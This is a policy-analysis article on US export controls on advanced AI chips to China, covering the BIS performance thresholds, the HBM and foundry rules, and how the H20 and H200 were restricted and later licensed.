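The main training phase used 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek valued this at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading American models of 2024 that newer systems have since overtaken.

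The cut in link speed did not prevent a Chinese company from training a competitive model, but it did make the engineering harder. These papers don't show how much harder, because DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s for comparison. The limit on the number of chips may have mattered more. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. They don't specify which constraints.

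### Why BIS dropped the transfer-rate condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security published a replacement for the 2022 limits in October 2023, well before DeepSeek trained V3. The bureau explained that some chips the 2022 limits didn't restrict could train AI models nearly as well as those they did. It had learned this from public reporting, comments on the 2022 rule and US intelligence agencies. The new rule took effect on November 17, 2023. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* reported that the rule would end NVIDIA's sales of both chips to Chinese buyers.

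Once BIS removed the transfer-rate condition, slower links no longer kept a chip with a high processing score outside the controls. If BIS had instead lowered the threshold from 600 GB/s to, say, 300, NVIDIA might have slowed the links again, and buyers could have added network adapters and rearranged their software, as DeepSeek did.

In the published rule, BIS told one commenter that it was retaining the transfer rate in 3A090, but the new limits in the same document do not include one. National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) also lists the transfer rate as removed.

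BIS still saw a possible role for link speed, and asked the public whether it could exempt chips whose hardware prevented them from working in very large groups. In its example, up to 256 AI chips in a product could communicate quickly with one another, but communication with anything outside the product was limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. The chips would verify each other with cryptographic keys stored in tamperproof hardware. Buyers could then train small or medium-sized models, but not combine thousands of chips to train a very large one.

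### The two tiers and the density limits

The 2023 rule kept 4,800 as the main limit, now measured in TPP, and added lower limits that depend on performance density. A data-center chip can fall under 3A090 in four ways.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | At least 4,800 | Any |
| 3A090.a | At least 1,600 | At least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | At least 2,400 but below 4,800 | At least 1.6 but below 5.92 |
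| 3A090.b | At least 1,600 | At least 3.2 but below 5.92 |

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Under the 2022 rule, a manufacturer could have divided the H100's circuits among four chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, and sold all four to China without a license under 3A090, however fast their links were. Because dividing a chip does not lower its density, the manufacturer would have to divide the circuits among ten chips under the 2023 rule to bring each one below the entry's minimum TPP.

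Ten small chips are a poor substitute for one large chip because they need more packaging and connections, and data moves more slowly between chips than within one. The density limits make it more expensive to replace one large chip with several small ones, but a determined buyer could still do it.

BIS did not show how it arrived at the figure of 5.92 in its explanation of the rule. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 has this performance density if its die is about 811 square millimeters, close to the size of the H100's. BIS may therefore have chosen the figure by calculating the performance density of a chip at the old limit with one of the largest dies in use.

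The limits in 3A090.b set a minimum die area for chips that avoid the entry. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 must have a density below 3.2, which requires a die area of more than 500 square millimeters at the bottom of the range and more than 750 at the top. At a TPP of 2,400, the density limit drops to 1.6, and the required area doubles to more than 1,500. A data-center chip built on one die the size of the A100's or H100's, a little over 800 square millimeters, can therefore avoid 3A090 only if its TPP is below 2,400.

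### The notified exception and gaming chips

A license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) covers some chips above these limits, because BIS did not want to treat them all like an H100. It lets exporters notify BIS instead of applying for a license. The requirements for exports to China depend on the chip's scores and on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed it for data centers.

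| Chip's scores | For data centers | Not for data centers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPP of at least 4,800 | License, with presumption of denial | Notification |
| TPP below 4,800 but density of at least 5.92 (3A090.a) | License, with presumption of denial | Outside 3A090 |
| Within 3A090.b | Notification | Outside 3A090 |

To use the exception for China, the exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment under it. If BIS and the other export control agencies do not object during the 25-day review, the exporter receives a confirmation number and can ship. If they object, the exporter cannot use the exception. It is also unavailable for military users or uses.

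The government can therefore block these sales, but the exporter gets an answer within a fixed time and does not face a presumption of denial. BIS expected 3,000 notifications a year, compared with 200 additional license applications from the rule's other changes. It evidently regarded notification as the normal procedure for chips in the middle range.

The column for chips not meant for data centers mainly covers gaming graphics cards. These do much the same arithmetic as AI chips. BIS exempted those below a TPP of 4,800 because it worried that ordinary cards would exceed the new lower limits as they improved. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) noted that the notification requirement would apply to only a few high-end gaming chips.

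This brought the manufacturer's intentions back into a test that otherwise relied on measurements. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 6 needs a license for China if its maker markets it for data centers, but is outside 3A090 if its maker designs and sells it for gaming. A buyer, however, may have other plans and install gaming cards in a server. BIS seemed aware that the distinction was rough and asked for comments on how to define non-data-center chips more precisely.

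### Which comments BIS accepted

BIS counted 43 responsive comments on the October 2022 rule and sorted them into 78 topics. It mostly accepted requests to make the controls clearer and rejected requests to make them narrower.

The most important comments that BIS accepted concerned the processing score. Commenters pointed out that BIS had not defined an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. One asked whether the term covered any kind of data processing, which might extend the controls to parts for network routers. BIS replied that it had not intended to control telecommunications equipment.

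The wording on bit length had a similar problem, because BIS had defined it as the largest width of any input or output of the operation. AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers and add up the results in a 32-bit format. Someone who counted the 32-bit output could have calculated a score of 19,968 for the A100 instead of 4,992, although BIS's example pointed to the lower figure. BIS worked with its technical advisory committee on information systems to replace the old score with TPP, which uses only the widths of the numbers being multiplied. It had considered publishing a manual on the old calculation but decided a simpler formula was better.

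BIS also accepted complaints about a catch-all clause in the 2022 rule. The clause covered any item elsewhere on the control list that matched the performance of 3A090 or of 4A090, the entry for computers containing such chips. Exporters said their compliance systems could not handle an item that belonged to one entry but followed the license requirements of another. BIS responded by adding the ".z" paragraphs to nine specific entries. It also removed a national security control that it had unintentionally applied to some computer technology. That control had created new license requirements for almost every country.

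Several other requests failed:

- One commenter wanted BIS to exempt civilian computers that happened to contain a single controlled chip. BIS refused because buyers could then get controlled chips by buying them inside larger products.
- Another asked BIS to limit its control over foreign-made goods to products that already needed a license for China, warning that foreign manufacturers would otherwise stop using American technology. BIS declined to narrow the rules.
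- Commenters asked for consultation before rules took effect and for longer delays. BIS agreed that both could help, but said that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts.
- One commenter questioned whether the changes to the rules on foreign-made goods were legal. BIS answered in a single sentence that they were consistent with ECRA.

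BIS acknowledged a few problems but postponed solving them. One commenter pointed out that Chinese customers could avoid the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. BIS shared the concern and asked cloud companies how it might regulate such rentals. It returned to the question in November 2026. Another commenter warned that the controls had given Chinese suppliers a significant boost. BIS acknowledged the risk and asked for specific information on what Chinese companies could make.

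### The H20 and the problem of a published limit

NVIDIA's H20, its next data-center chip for China, has a peak dense rate of about 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, 15 percent of the H100's. On a die the size of the H100's, its performance density is about 2.9.

The H20 falls just short of both thresholds for 3A090.b. At the H20's density, the first requires a TPP of at least 2,400, and the H20 is 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below that. The second requires a TPP of at least 1,600, which the H20 easily exceeds, but also a density of at least 3.2, about 10 percent more than the H20 has.

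The large die is part of the reason. If NVIDIA had fitted the same performance onto 740 square millimeters, the H20's density would have reached 3.2 and exporters would have had to notify BIS. BIS counts the whole area of the die, including any unused circuits, so a manufacturer can lower both TPP and density by disabling parts of a large chip. NVIDIA would have gained very little by adding a second die of the same size. The chip would have had to stay below a density of 1.6, limiting its TPP to about 2,600, or 10 percent more computing power for twice the area.

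The H20 is therefore close to the fastest chip that a manufacturer could build on one large die and sell to China without a license or notification under the 2023 limits. Those limits did not cover memory speed and no longer covered link speed, so NVIDIA could make both as fast as it liked. In April 2025, BIS sent NVIDIA a letter requiring a license for the H20, without changing the published limits.

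Companies design products like this just below a published limit because the law treats chips on either side of it so differently. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368, could be sold freely, but at 2,400 the government would have had 25 days to block each new order. Chip designers can control performance to within a percent or so, and they can see from the formula exactly what they must reduce. They will try to reduce whatever matters least to their customers.

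A limit can still constrain buyers considerably when companies design chips to fit under it, provided it measures something buyers need. To meet the 2022 limits, NVIDIA cut the A800's link speed by a third but did not reduce its arithmetic speed. To meet the 2023 limits, it had to make the H20's arithmetic speed 85 percent lower than the H100's. That is a serious loss for training large models, which takes enormous computation, but it matters less for running a finished model, where memory speed is often the bottleneck. Judged by the performance lost, the 2023 limits were stronger than the 2022 ones, even though NVIDIA found a way to sell under both.

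NVIDIA defended the A800 by saying that the chip "meets the US Government's clear test for reduced export control". This seems right as a matter of law. Evasion normally means smuggling, false paperwork or a concealed buyer, and NVIDIA was openly selling a product that BIS had chosen not to restrict. Kendler had told companies that BIS had drawn the rule narrowly to affect commerce as little as possible. When a commenter suggested that companies' compliance programs reduced the need for more controls, BIS itself replied that such programs are "designed to follow the rules as they are written".

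In 2023, BIS responded to what it called "technical workarounds" by changing the limits. It was sensible to make this the government's responsibility, because a company cannot be expected to guess which lawful sales the government will later regret, especially when a competitor may make the sale instead. But a sale being lawful does not show that the limit is set correctly, and the H800 is good evidence that the 2022 limit was not.

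BIS could discourage companies from designing chips right up to the limit by making the limit vaguer, for example by controlling any chip "useful for training advanced AI". Exporters would then have to guess what officials meant. Commenters had already warned that smaller companies were unsure how to apply the 2022 rule and might refuse legitimate sales to be safe. They asked for a clearer formula, and BIS adopted one that also made it easier to design a chip like the H20.

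## Limits on memory and on chip manufacture, 2024 to 2026

NVIDIA's H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but can generate text for a single user faster because its memory is faster. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory speed. In December 2024 BIS put a limit on memory itself. Six weeks later it gave chip factories a separate test based on the number of transistors, because a factory often cannot tell what TPP a customer's chip will have.

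### Why arithmetic speed alone misjudges a chip

A language model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For each token, the chip has to read all the model's active weights from memory and do one multiplication and one addition with each. A chip serving one user therefore spends far more time reading weights than calculating with them.

At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of either an H20 (96 gigabytes) or an H100 SXM (80 gigabytes). Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two per parameter.

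| | H20 | H100 SXM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 |
| Time to read the weights once | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms |
| Time for one token's arithmetic | 0.47 ms | 0.07 ms |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 57 | 48 |

The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower task determines how long the work takes. Here the slower task is reading, and the H20 is 19 percent faster because its memory is 19 percent faster. Its arithmetic units are idle about 97 percent of the time.

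The H100 does better with many users, because a chip can read the weights once and use them to produce a token in each of many conversations. On these figures, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic at 37 simultaneous conversations and the H100 at 295. The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 conversations and would be almost seven times as fast at 295. Its advantage is smaller in practice, because the chip must also read each conversation's stored intermediate results separately, and after loading this model the H100 has only 10 gigabytes left for them, compared with 26 on the H20.

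The H100 is also much faster at processing a long prompt and at training, because in both tasks a chip can work on all the words of a text at once. A limit on arithmetic therefore restricts training more than it restricts the use of a finished model. This weakness in the limit grew once models began writing out long chains of reasoning before answering and developers began training models partly on text that the models generate themselves.

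### The December 2024 limit on high-bandwidth memory

AI chips get their memory speed from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed right beside the processor. Vertical connections called through-silicon vias run through the stack. BIS justified a control on HBM in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) by saying that advanced AI models and supercomputers need HBM's capacity and bandwidth.

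The new paragraph, 3A090.c, requires a license to send HBM to Macau or a D:5 country if its "memory bandwidth density" exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter:

memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the package or stack.

The H100 SXM has five active stacks, each supplying about 670 GB/s. If a stack covers roughly 110 square millimeters, its density is about 6 GB/s per square millimeter, three times the limit. A typical graphics-card memory chip supplies 64 GB/s from a package of about 170 square millimeters, for a density of 0.4. HBM is therefore well above the limit and ordinary memory well below it, and a manufacturer could not bring HBM under the limit with a small adjustment like the one that produced the H20. Selling smaller stacks does not help either, because the limit is on bandwidth per unit of area. BIS applied the limit whether or not the memory conforms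 to the industry's HBM standards, so a supplier cannot avoid it by renaming the product.

The biggest gap was memory already attached to a processor. Paragraph 3A090.c does not cover a package that contains both HBM and logic if its main function is processing. BIS did cover HBM fixed to a chip that only controls the memory, so a supplier cannot claim the exclusion by adding a token piece of logic. But an H20 is plainly a processor, so a Chinese company could buy HBM as part of an H20 without a license, even though it needed one to buy the same memory for its own processor.

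This makes sense if the aim was to slow Chinese production of AI chips, since the other paragraphs of 3A090 already covered finished processors. However, BIS did not publish a limit on a processor's total memory bandwidth until January 2026, when it made one a condition for easier review of chips such as the H200.

The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM control until December 31, which gave Chinese companies four weeks to stock up.

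BIS made a mistake in another memory threshold. It restricts equipment and services for factories that make advanced memory, which it had defined since 2022 by an "18-nanometer half-pitch". In December 2024 it replaced that phrase with measurements from an industry roadmap: a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. The roadmap's figures came from a theoretical model, and real memory of that class was less dense, so some factories that BIS meant to cover fell outside the definition. In January 2025 BIS changed the figures to 0.0026 and 0.20 and added a third test, more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die. It fixed the error in six weeks, which few agencies could do under ordinary procedure, but any memory manufacturer could probably have pointed it out beforehand.

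### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

Controls on finished chips can also fail if a restricted company gets a foreign factory to make chips it designed. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company for which it had made a matching chip. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

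The chairman of the House Select Committee on China later wrote to BIS that exports of unpackaged dies had let Huawei obtain millions of them.

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips that other companies design. A separate company, called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), often does the packaging, which means mounting the dies on a base, connecting them to memory and testing the result.

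This division of labor makes TPP hard for a foundry to check. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a customer's contract may forbid the foundry from analyzing the design file, and that the file might not reveal the chip's performance anyway. A customer can also order a die within the limits and have an OSAT combine it with others into a package that exceeds them.

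In October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat any order for a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign and investigate it. The A100 has 54 billion, so the threshold would have covered it, but BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion could also exceed the 3A090 limits. Foundries had no guidance for those orders beyond what the customer told them.

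### The presumption and the ways to rebut it

The January 2025 rule, usually called the foundry due diligence rule, reversed the default. A foundry or OSAT shipping a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process must now presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The presumption also covers many phone and car chips. Unless the company can rebut it with more than the customer's word, it must follow the license requirements for an H100-class chip. BIS published the rule on January 16 and required compliance from January 31.

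A foundry or OSAT can rebut the presumption in three ways:

| Route | Who vouches for the chip | What they attest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | An approved or authorized designer | TPP and performance density below the 3A090.a limits |
| b | The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and D:5 countries | Transistor count below the limit |
| c | An approved OSAT that packages the chip | Transistor count below the limit |

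Route a still relies on the designer's figures, but only if the government has some reason to trust the designer. BIS initially listed 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, Apple and Qualcomm, and 24 approved OSATs. A designer headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries could be "authorized" without being on the list if it had no Chinese parent and gave the foundry information about itself, which the foundry reported to BIS every quarter. BIS expected the rule to bring in 375 more license applications a year. That is a small number for such a broad presumption, so BIS must have expected companies to rebut the presumption in nearly every case.

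Authorized status was meant to be temporary. After April 13, 2026, a designer would have needed to apply for approval, and its authorized status would have lapsed 180 days after it applied. Days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to December 31. S&P Global reported that BIS needed more time to process applications. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at Commerce, told S&P Global that designers in allied countries could keep their status without worrying about the 180-day limit.

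The foundry rule's more serious weakness came from its timing. Presuming that a chip belongs in 3A090.a restricts a shipment only if 3A090.a chips need a license for that destination. The rule relied on the worldwide license requirement that the AI Diffusion Rule had created days earlier. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, companies had reason to question whether the presumption still restricted shipments to, say, Singapore. The committee chairman warned that the announcement left it unclear whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the new checks, and urged BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied.

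### A transistor limit that rises on a schedule

BIS chose transistor count because companies in the supply chain can verify it. The foundry can multiply the die's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimeter. For TSMC's 7-nanometer process, which fits roughly 90 million, a die smaller than about 333 square millimeters stays under 30 billion transistors. This method overestimates because designers rarely pack a die to the maximum. It would give the A100 about 74 billion transistors instead of 54 billion. In close cases the foundry or OSAT may use the design file for a better estimate. It must add up the transistors in all the advanced logic dies in the final package, so splitting a processor into several dies doesn't lower the total.

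The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. That is probably right for the average order, but much less so for a customer trying to evade the controls. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. If a designer could keep the same proportions in a chip with 29 billion transistors, its TPP would be about 5,700, well above the 3A090.a threshold of 4,800. The chip would still legally fall under 3A090.a, but the foundry would no longer have to presume that it did, and an evader needs little more than the absence of that presumption.

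For packages without HBM, the limit rises over time. The schedule in the January 2025 text has an odd gap:

| Year of shipment | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion, read literally |
| 2029 onward | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The text applies the 35-billion-transistor limit to shipments "completed in 2027" and the 40 billion limit to those completed in 2029 or later, but doesn't mention 2028. A chip with 33 billion transistors could therefore pass in 2027, fail in 2028 and pass again in 2029. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last through 2028. If another paragraph of the same note is read literally, foundries would presume that chips *below* 30 billion are controlled, the reverse of BIS's explanation. Both look like drafting errors in a rule that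 nobody outside the government had read before publication.

BIS did not explain why it scheduled increases for the transistor limit but none for TPP. The most likely reason is that the two limits serve different purposes. Transistor count is a proxy that helps foundries tell suspicious orders from ordinary ones, and ordinary chips gain transistors with every generation. Apple's M4, a 2024 processor for tablets and laptops, already has 28 billion. A fixed limit would flag more and more harmless products, wasting foundries' and BIS's time. The increases apply only to packages without HBM, which fits this explanation because few ordinary consumer chips use HBM and most leading AI chips do.

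TPP measures what BIS wants to restrict, so scheduling increases in the TPP limit would commit BIS to allowing Chinese buyers better hardware every few years. BIS can raise that limit at any time, and has reason to save the decision for a negotiation. But a company designing a chip in 2025 to ship in 2027 benefits from knowing the transistor limit in advance. The scheduled increases in the transistor limit are also modest, totaling a third over four years.

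### What the industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents nearly all of the US industry by revenue, commented on the rule six weeks after companies had to start complying. SIA (2025) accepted the need for controls but thought the presumption covered far too many chips. It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used for AI training.

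The exemption would have been riskier than it sounds, because an H100 scaled down to 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of almost 2,000 and a performance density above 19, enough to fall under 3A090.a. SIA anticipated part of this concern and suggested that BIS could limit the exemption to chips without HBM or fast connections to other dies. With that condition, the request seems reasonable, since small chips are of little use for large models if they can't work closely together.

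SIA's more technical complaints are harder to dismiss:

- An approved OSAT has to vouch for the finished package before the foundry ships it the dies. At that point there is no finished package to examine, so the OSAT can only vouch for a plan.
- Designers fill empty areas of a die with "dummy" transistors that do no work but help the factory produce an even surface. The rule did not say whether these count toward the 30 billion.
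- Foundries often put several customers' prototypes on one wafer to share the cost. SIA wanted an exemption for these wafers, or at least for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run.
- The rule did not say whether approval of a parent company extends to its subsidiaries.

If BIS had taken comments on the rule beforehand, companies would have raised complaints like the one about OSATs. BIS wrote the rule partly because companies had asked for clearer guidance in comments on the earlier chip rules, but it did not let them check the details.

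### The November 2026 amendment

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the routes on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. BIS said it wanted oversight of companies that are headquartered in certain countries and use advanced factories in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, whether the change affects a designer that is neither approved nor authorized depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

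이 (2026), in the Korean trade-press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that routes b and c are now closed if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 (which include China and Russia), or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, leaving only route a. The concern is that Chinese investors could set up a front company in Southeast Asia, keep each chip under the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make it. The H100 comparison above suggests that this could work.

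Under the amendment, an honest chip designer in Singapore has to apply for approved status, because Singapore is not in the country groups that qualify for authorized status. Until BIS approves the designer, a foundry may need a license to send it even a small chip for a car. BIS had already needed eight extra months for applications from allied countries, and the amendment gives more companies a reason to apply.

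A Chinese-owned designer is in a worse position, because BIS does not accept companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or D:5 countries onto the approved list. Routes b and c are also closed, so the designer cannot rebut the presumption. In 2025 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi introduced a phone processor with 19 billion transistors, made by TSMC. Under the January 2025 rule, the foundry or an approved OSAT could have cleared a chip like that by attesting to its transistor count. Under the amendment, the foundry would have to treat it as a data-center AI chip and apply for a license. The amendment therefore affects chips well beyond AI hardware, and the scheduled increases make no difference to these designers.

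Foundries and OSATs could also lose business. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are Korean, including Samsung, and 이 reports worry in South Korea because small designers without approved status had been the main users of the closed routes. In Malaysia, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for clearer guidance and support for companies facing the stricter license requirements in general. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, two months after the amendment took effect.

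## Letters, guidance and licensing policy: how the line moved for the H20 and H200

In April 2025, BIS used a letter to stop NVIDIA's sales of the H20 to China. In January 2026, it changed how it reviews license applications, which made it possible to sell the much faster H200 there. The thresholds in 3A090 remained as they had been since 2023, so an exporter who followed only the control list would have missed both changes.

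### How an "is informed" letter works

ECRA lets BIS impose a license requirement by "specific notice" to a company. The EAR apply that power to military uses in section 744.21, and to supercomputers and advanced chip production in China and certain other places in section 744.23. Under either section, BIS can inform a company that it needs a license because there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will end up in one of these uses, without having to show that any diversion has happened. Only a designated senior official can issue or authorize the notice, and an oral notice must be followed by a written one within two working days.

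A letter binds only the company that receives it. A rival with an equally fast chip can keep exporting until it gets one too, which is presumably why BIS wrote to both NVIDIA and AMD in 2022 and again in 2025. A letter can name a product or a customer, or it can set a formula that also covers chips the company has not yet designed. Commerce also issued a company-specific directive on AI models in June 2026.

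BIS does not publish these letters. They do not amend the EAR, so they need not appear in the Federal Register, and they may reveal a company's customers or what intelligence agencies know about those customers. However, as the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks explains, ECRA requires Commerce to provide licensing information when the chair or senior minority member of the relevant congressional committee asks for it.

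The public usually learns of a BIS letter from the company that received it. Companies listed on a US stock exchange have to tell investors about events that seriously affect their business, and NVIDIA disclosed its August 2022 letter after five days and its April 2025 letter after six. Private companies have no such duty, and a large listed company might not disclose a letter about a product that brings in little revenue. Outsiders therefore can't say how many letters BIS has sent about AI chips.

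### What NVIDIA disclosed

| Date of notice | Products named | Test for other chips | Effect NVIDIA reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 26, 2022 | A100, H100 | Peak performance and chip-to-chip speed both at roughly the A100's level or above | About $400 million in quarterly sales at risk |
| October 23, 2023 | A100, A800, H100, H800, L40S | TPP of at least 4,800 and designed or marketed for data centers | No meaningful near-term effect expected |
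| April 9, 2025 | H20 | Memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination equal to the H20's | $4.5 billion charge |

The August 2022 letter required a license "effective immediately" for exports to China and Russia, according to the filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The government told NVIDIA that it wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese and Russian military equipment. NVIDIA's customers could apply for licenses, but the company had no assurance that the government would grant any. Fortune (2022) reported that AMD also had to stop sending its MI250 to China.

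The letter also disrupted work unrelated to Chinese buyers. Converge Digest reported that NVIDIA warned it might have to move some operations out of China. Within days, the government authorized the exports NVIDIA needed to finish developing the H100 and let it keep filling orders through its Hong Kong facility for another year. BIS can make such corrections quickly because it is dealing with one company, but other affected firms have to request their own.

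Six weeks after the letter, BIS released the first version of 3A090, which used the same two-part test. NVIDIA therefore learned before its smaller competitors that a chip would escape the controls if its links were slow enough. The A800, which was designed that way, went into production in the third quarter of 2022. If this refers to the calendar quarter, production began before BIS had published the limit the chip was built to avoid.

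The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) had given exporters until November 17, 2023, to comply with its new chip limits. On October 23, it notified NVIDIA that the requirements for data-center chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 applied immediately. The change took away 25 days in which Chinese customers could have stocked up on A800s and H800s. NVIDIA expected little financial damage because buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make.

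In its April 2025 letter, BIS required a license for the H20, which fell just outside 3A090, and for any NVIDIA chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or some combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. AMD's MI308 also needed a license, according to Fortune (2025).

The 2022 test covered a chip only if it had both high arithmetic speed and high interconnect bandwidth, whereas the 2025 test covers any chip that matches the H20 in either memory or interconnect bandwidth. The 2025 test sets no threshold for arithmetic speed, which makes sense for a chip whose main attraction was its memory. BIS did not publish the test, so other chip designers could not know whether their products were close to the threshold.

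NVIDIA first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 inventory and purchase commitments. NVIDIA (2025) later reported a charge of $4.5 billion because it found other uses for some of the materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. A company that designs a chip to meet a published limit evidently runs a large risk that BIS will restrict it by other means.

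The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had argued for restricting the H20. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports the institute's view that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, "very likely in ..." of the supercomputer rule, and that DeepSeek's V3 cluster probably broke the rule too.

The claim about DeepSeek depends on which 32-bit rate one counts. BIS's definition of a supercomputer includes systems that reach 200 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) at 32 bits. If the H800 kept the H100's ordinary 32-bit rate of 67 trillion operations per second, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would total about 137 petaflops, which is under the threshold. NVIDIA's chips also have a faster mode that takes 32-bit numbers but multiplies them less precisely. Counting that mode gives a total of about 1,000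 petaflops, which is over the threshold.

### The H20 reversal and the 15 percent share

In July 2025, NVIDIA announced that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20. Fortune (2025) described the change as part of a truce in the US-China trade war. BIS could make the change just by starting to approve applications, without withdrawing the April letter or amending a regulation.

No public evidence suggests that the risk of Chinese supercomputers using the H20 had fallen in those three months. A license can carry conditions that reduce such a risk, so approving sales could have been consistent with the letter. Still, the timing suggests that the administration saw the H20 partly as something to bargain with, and a license requirement created by letter is convenient for bargaining.

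In August the administration added a charge, under which NVIDIA and AMD were to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales of the H20 and MI308 in China. On quarterly sales of $4.6 billion, NVIDIA would have owed $690 million.

This revenue-sharing arrangement had serious legal problems. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied that clause to a charge on cargo leaving American ports because the charge was based on the value of the goods, not the cost of government services. A percentage of revenue also seems to be a charge based on value. ECRA also forbids fees in connection with "the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application.

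Because the government decides whether the sale may happen at all, it is a weak defense to say that the companies agreed to pay and that a voluntary payment is neither a tax nor a fee. NVIDIA and AMD were the companies best placed to sue, but suing would have put their own licenses at risk. NVIDIA told investors that month that officials expected to receive 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it.

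### From a revenue share to a tariff

President Trump announced in December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. In his post, quoted by ArcaMax, he wrote that 25 percent "will be paid to the United States of America". The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that House Republicans responded within two weeks with a bill to give Congress a say over such sales.

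Allowing H200 exports is a much bigger concession than allowing H20 exports. The H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's, but its memory is only 20 percent faster, so a Chinese buyer gains mainly in training and in serving many users at once.

This time the administration had a more reliable way to collect, a 25 percent tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new review policy coincided with higher US tariffs on semiconductors defined by the same performance thresholds. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the January rule eases review only for chips exported from the United States after testing there. To qualify, an H200 bound for China therefore has to enter the United States first, and customs can charge the tariff when it does.

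The Constitution allows the federal government to tax imports. A critic could still call this tariff an export tax in disguise, especially since it exempted chips destined for American data centers. A court would agree only if it looked past the charge's form as an import tariff. A charge of 25 percent of the full price on NVIDIA's later sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter would be $600 million.

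### Limits drawn around two products

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule on January 15, 2026, and it took effect the same day. It moved applications for exports to end users in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory and includes HBM. The total covers all the memory the chip reads directly, whether in the same package or beside it on the board, so a manufacturer can't lower it by moving memory off the package.

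BIS named two chips that qualify, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. AMD lists the MI325X at 2,614.9 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second:

2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919.

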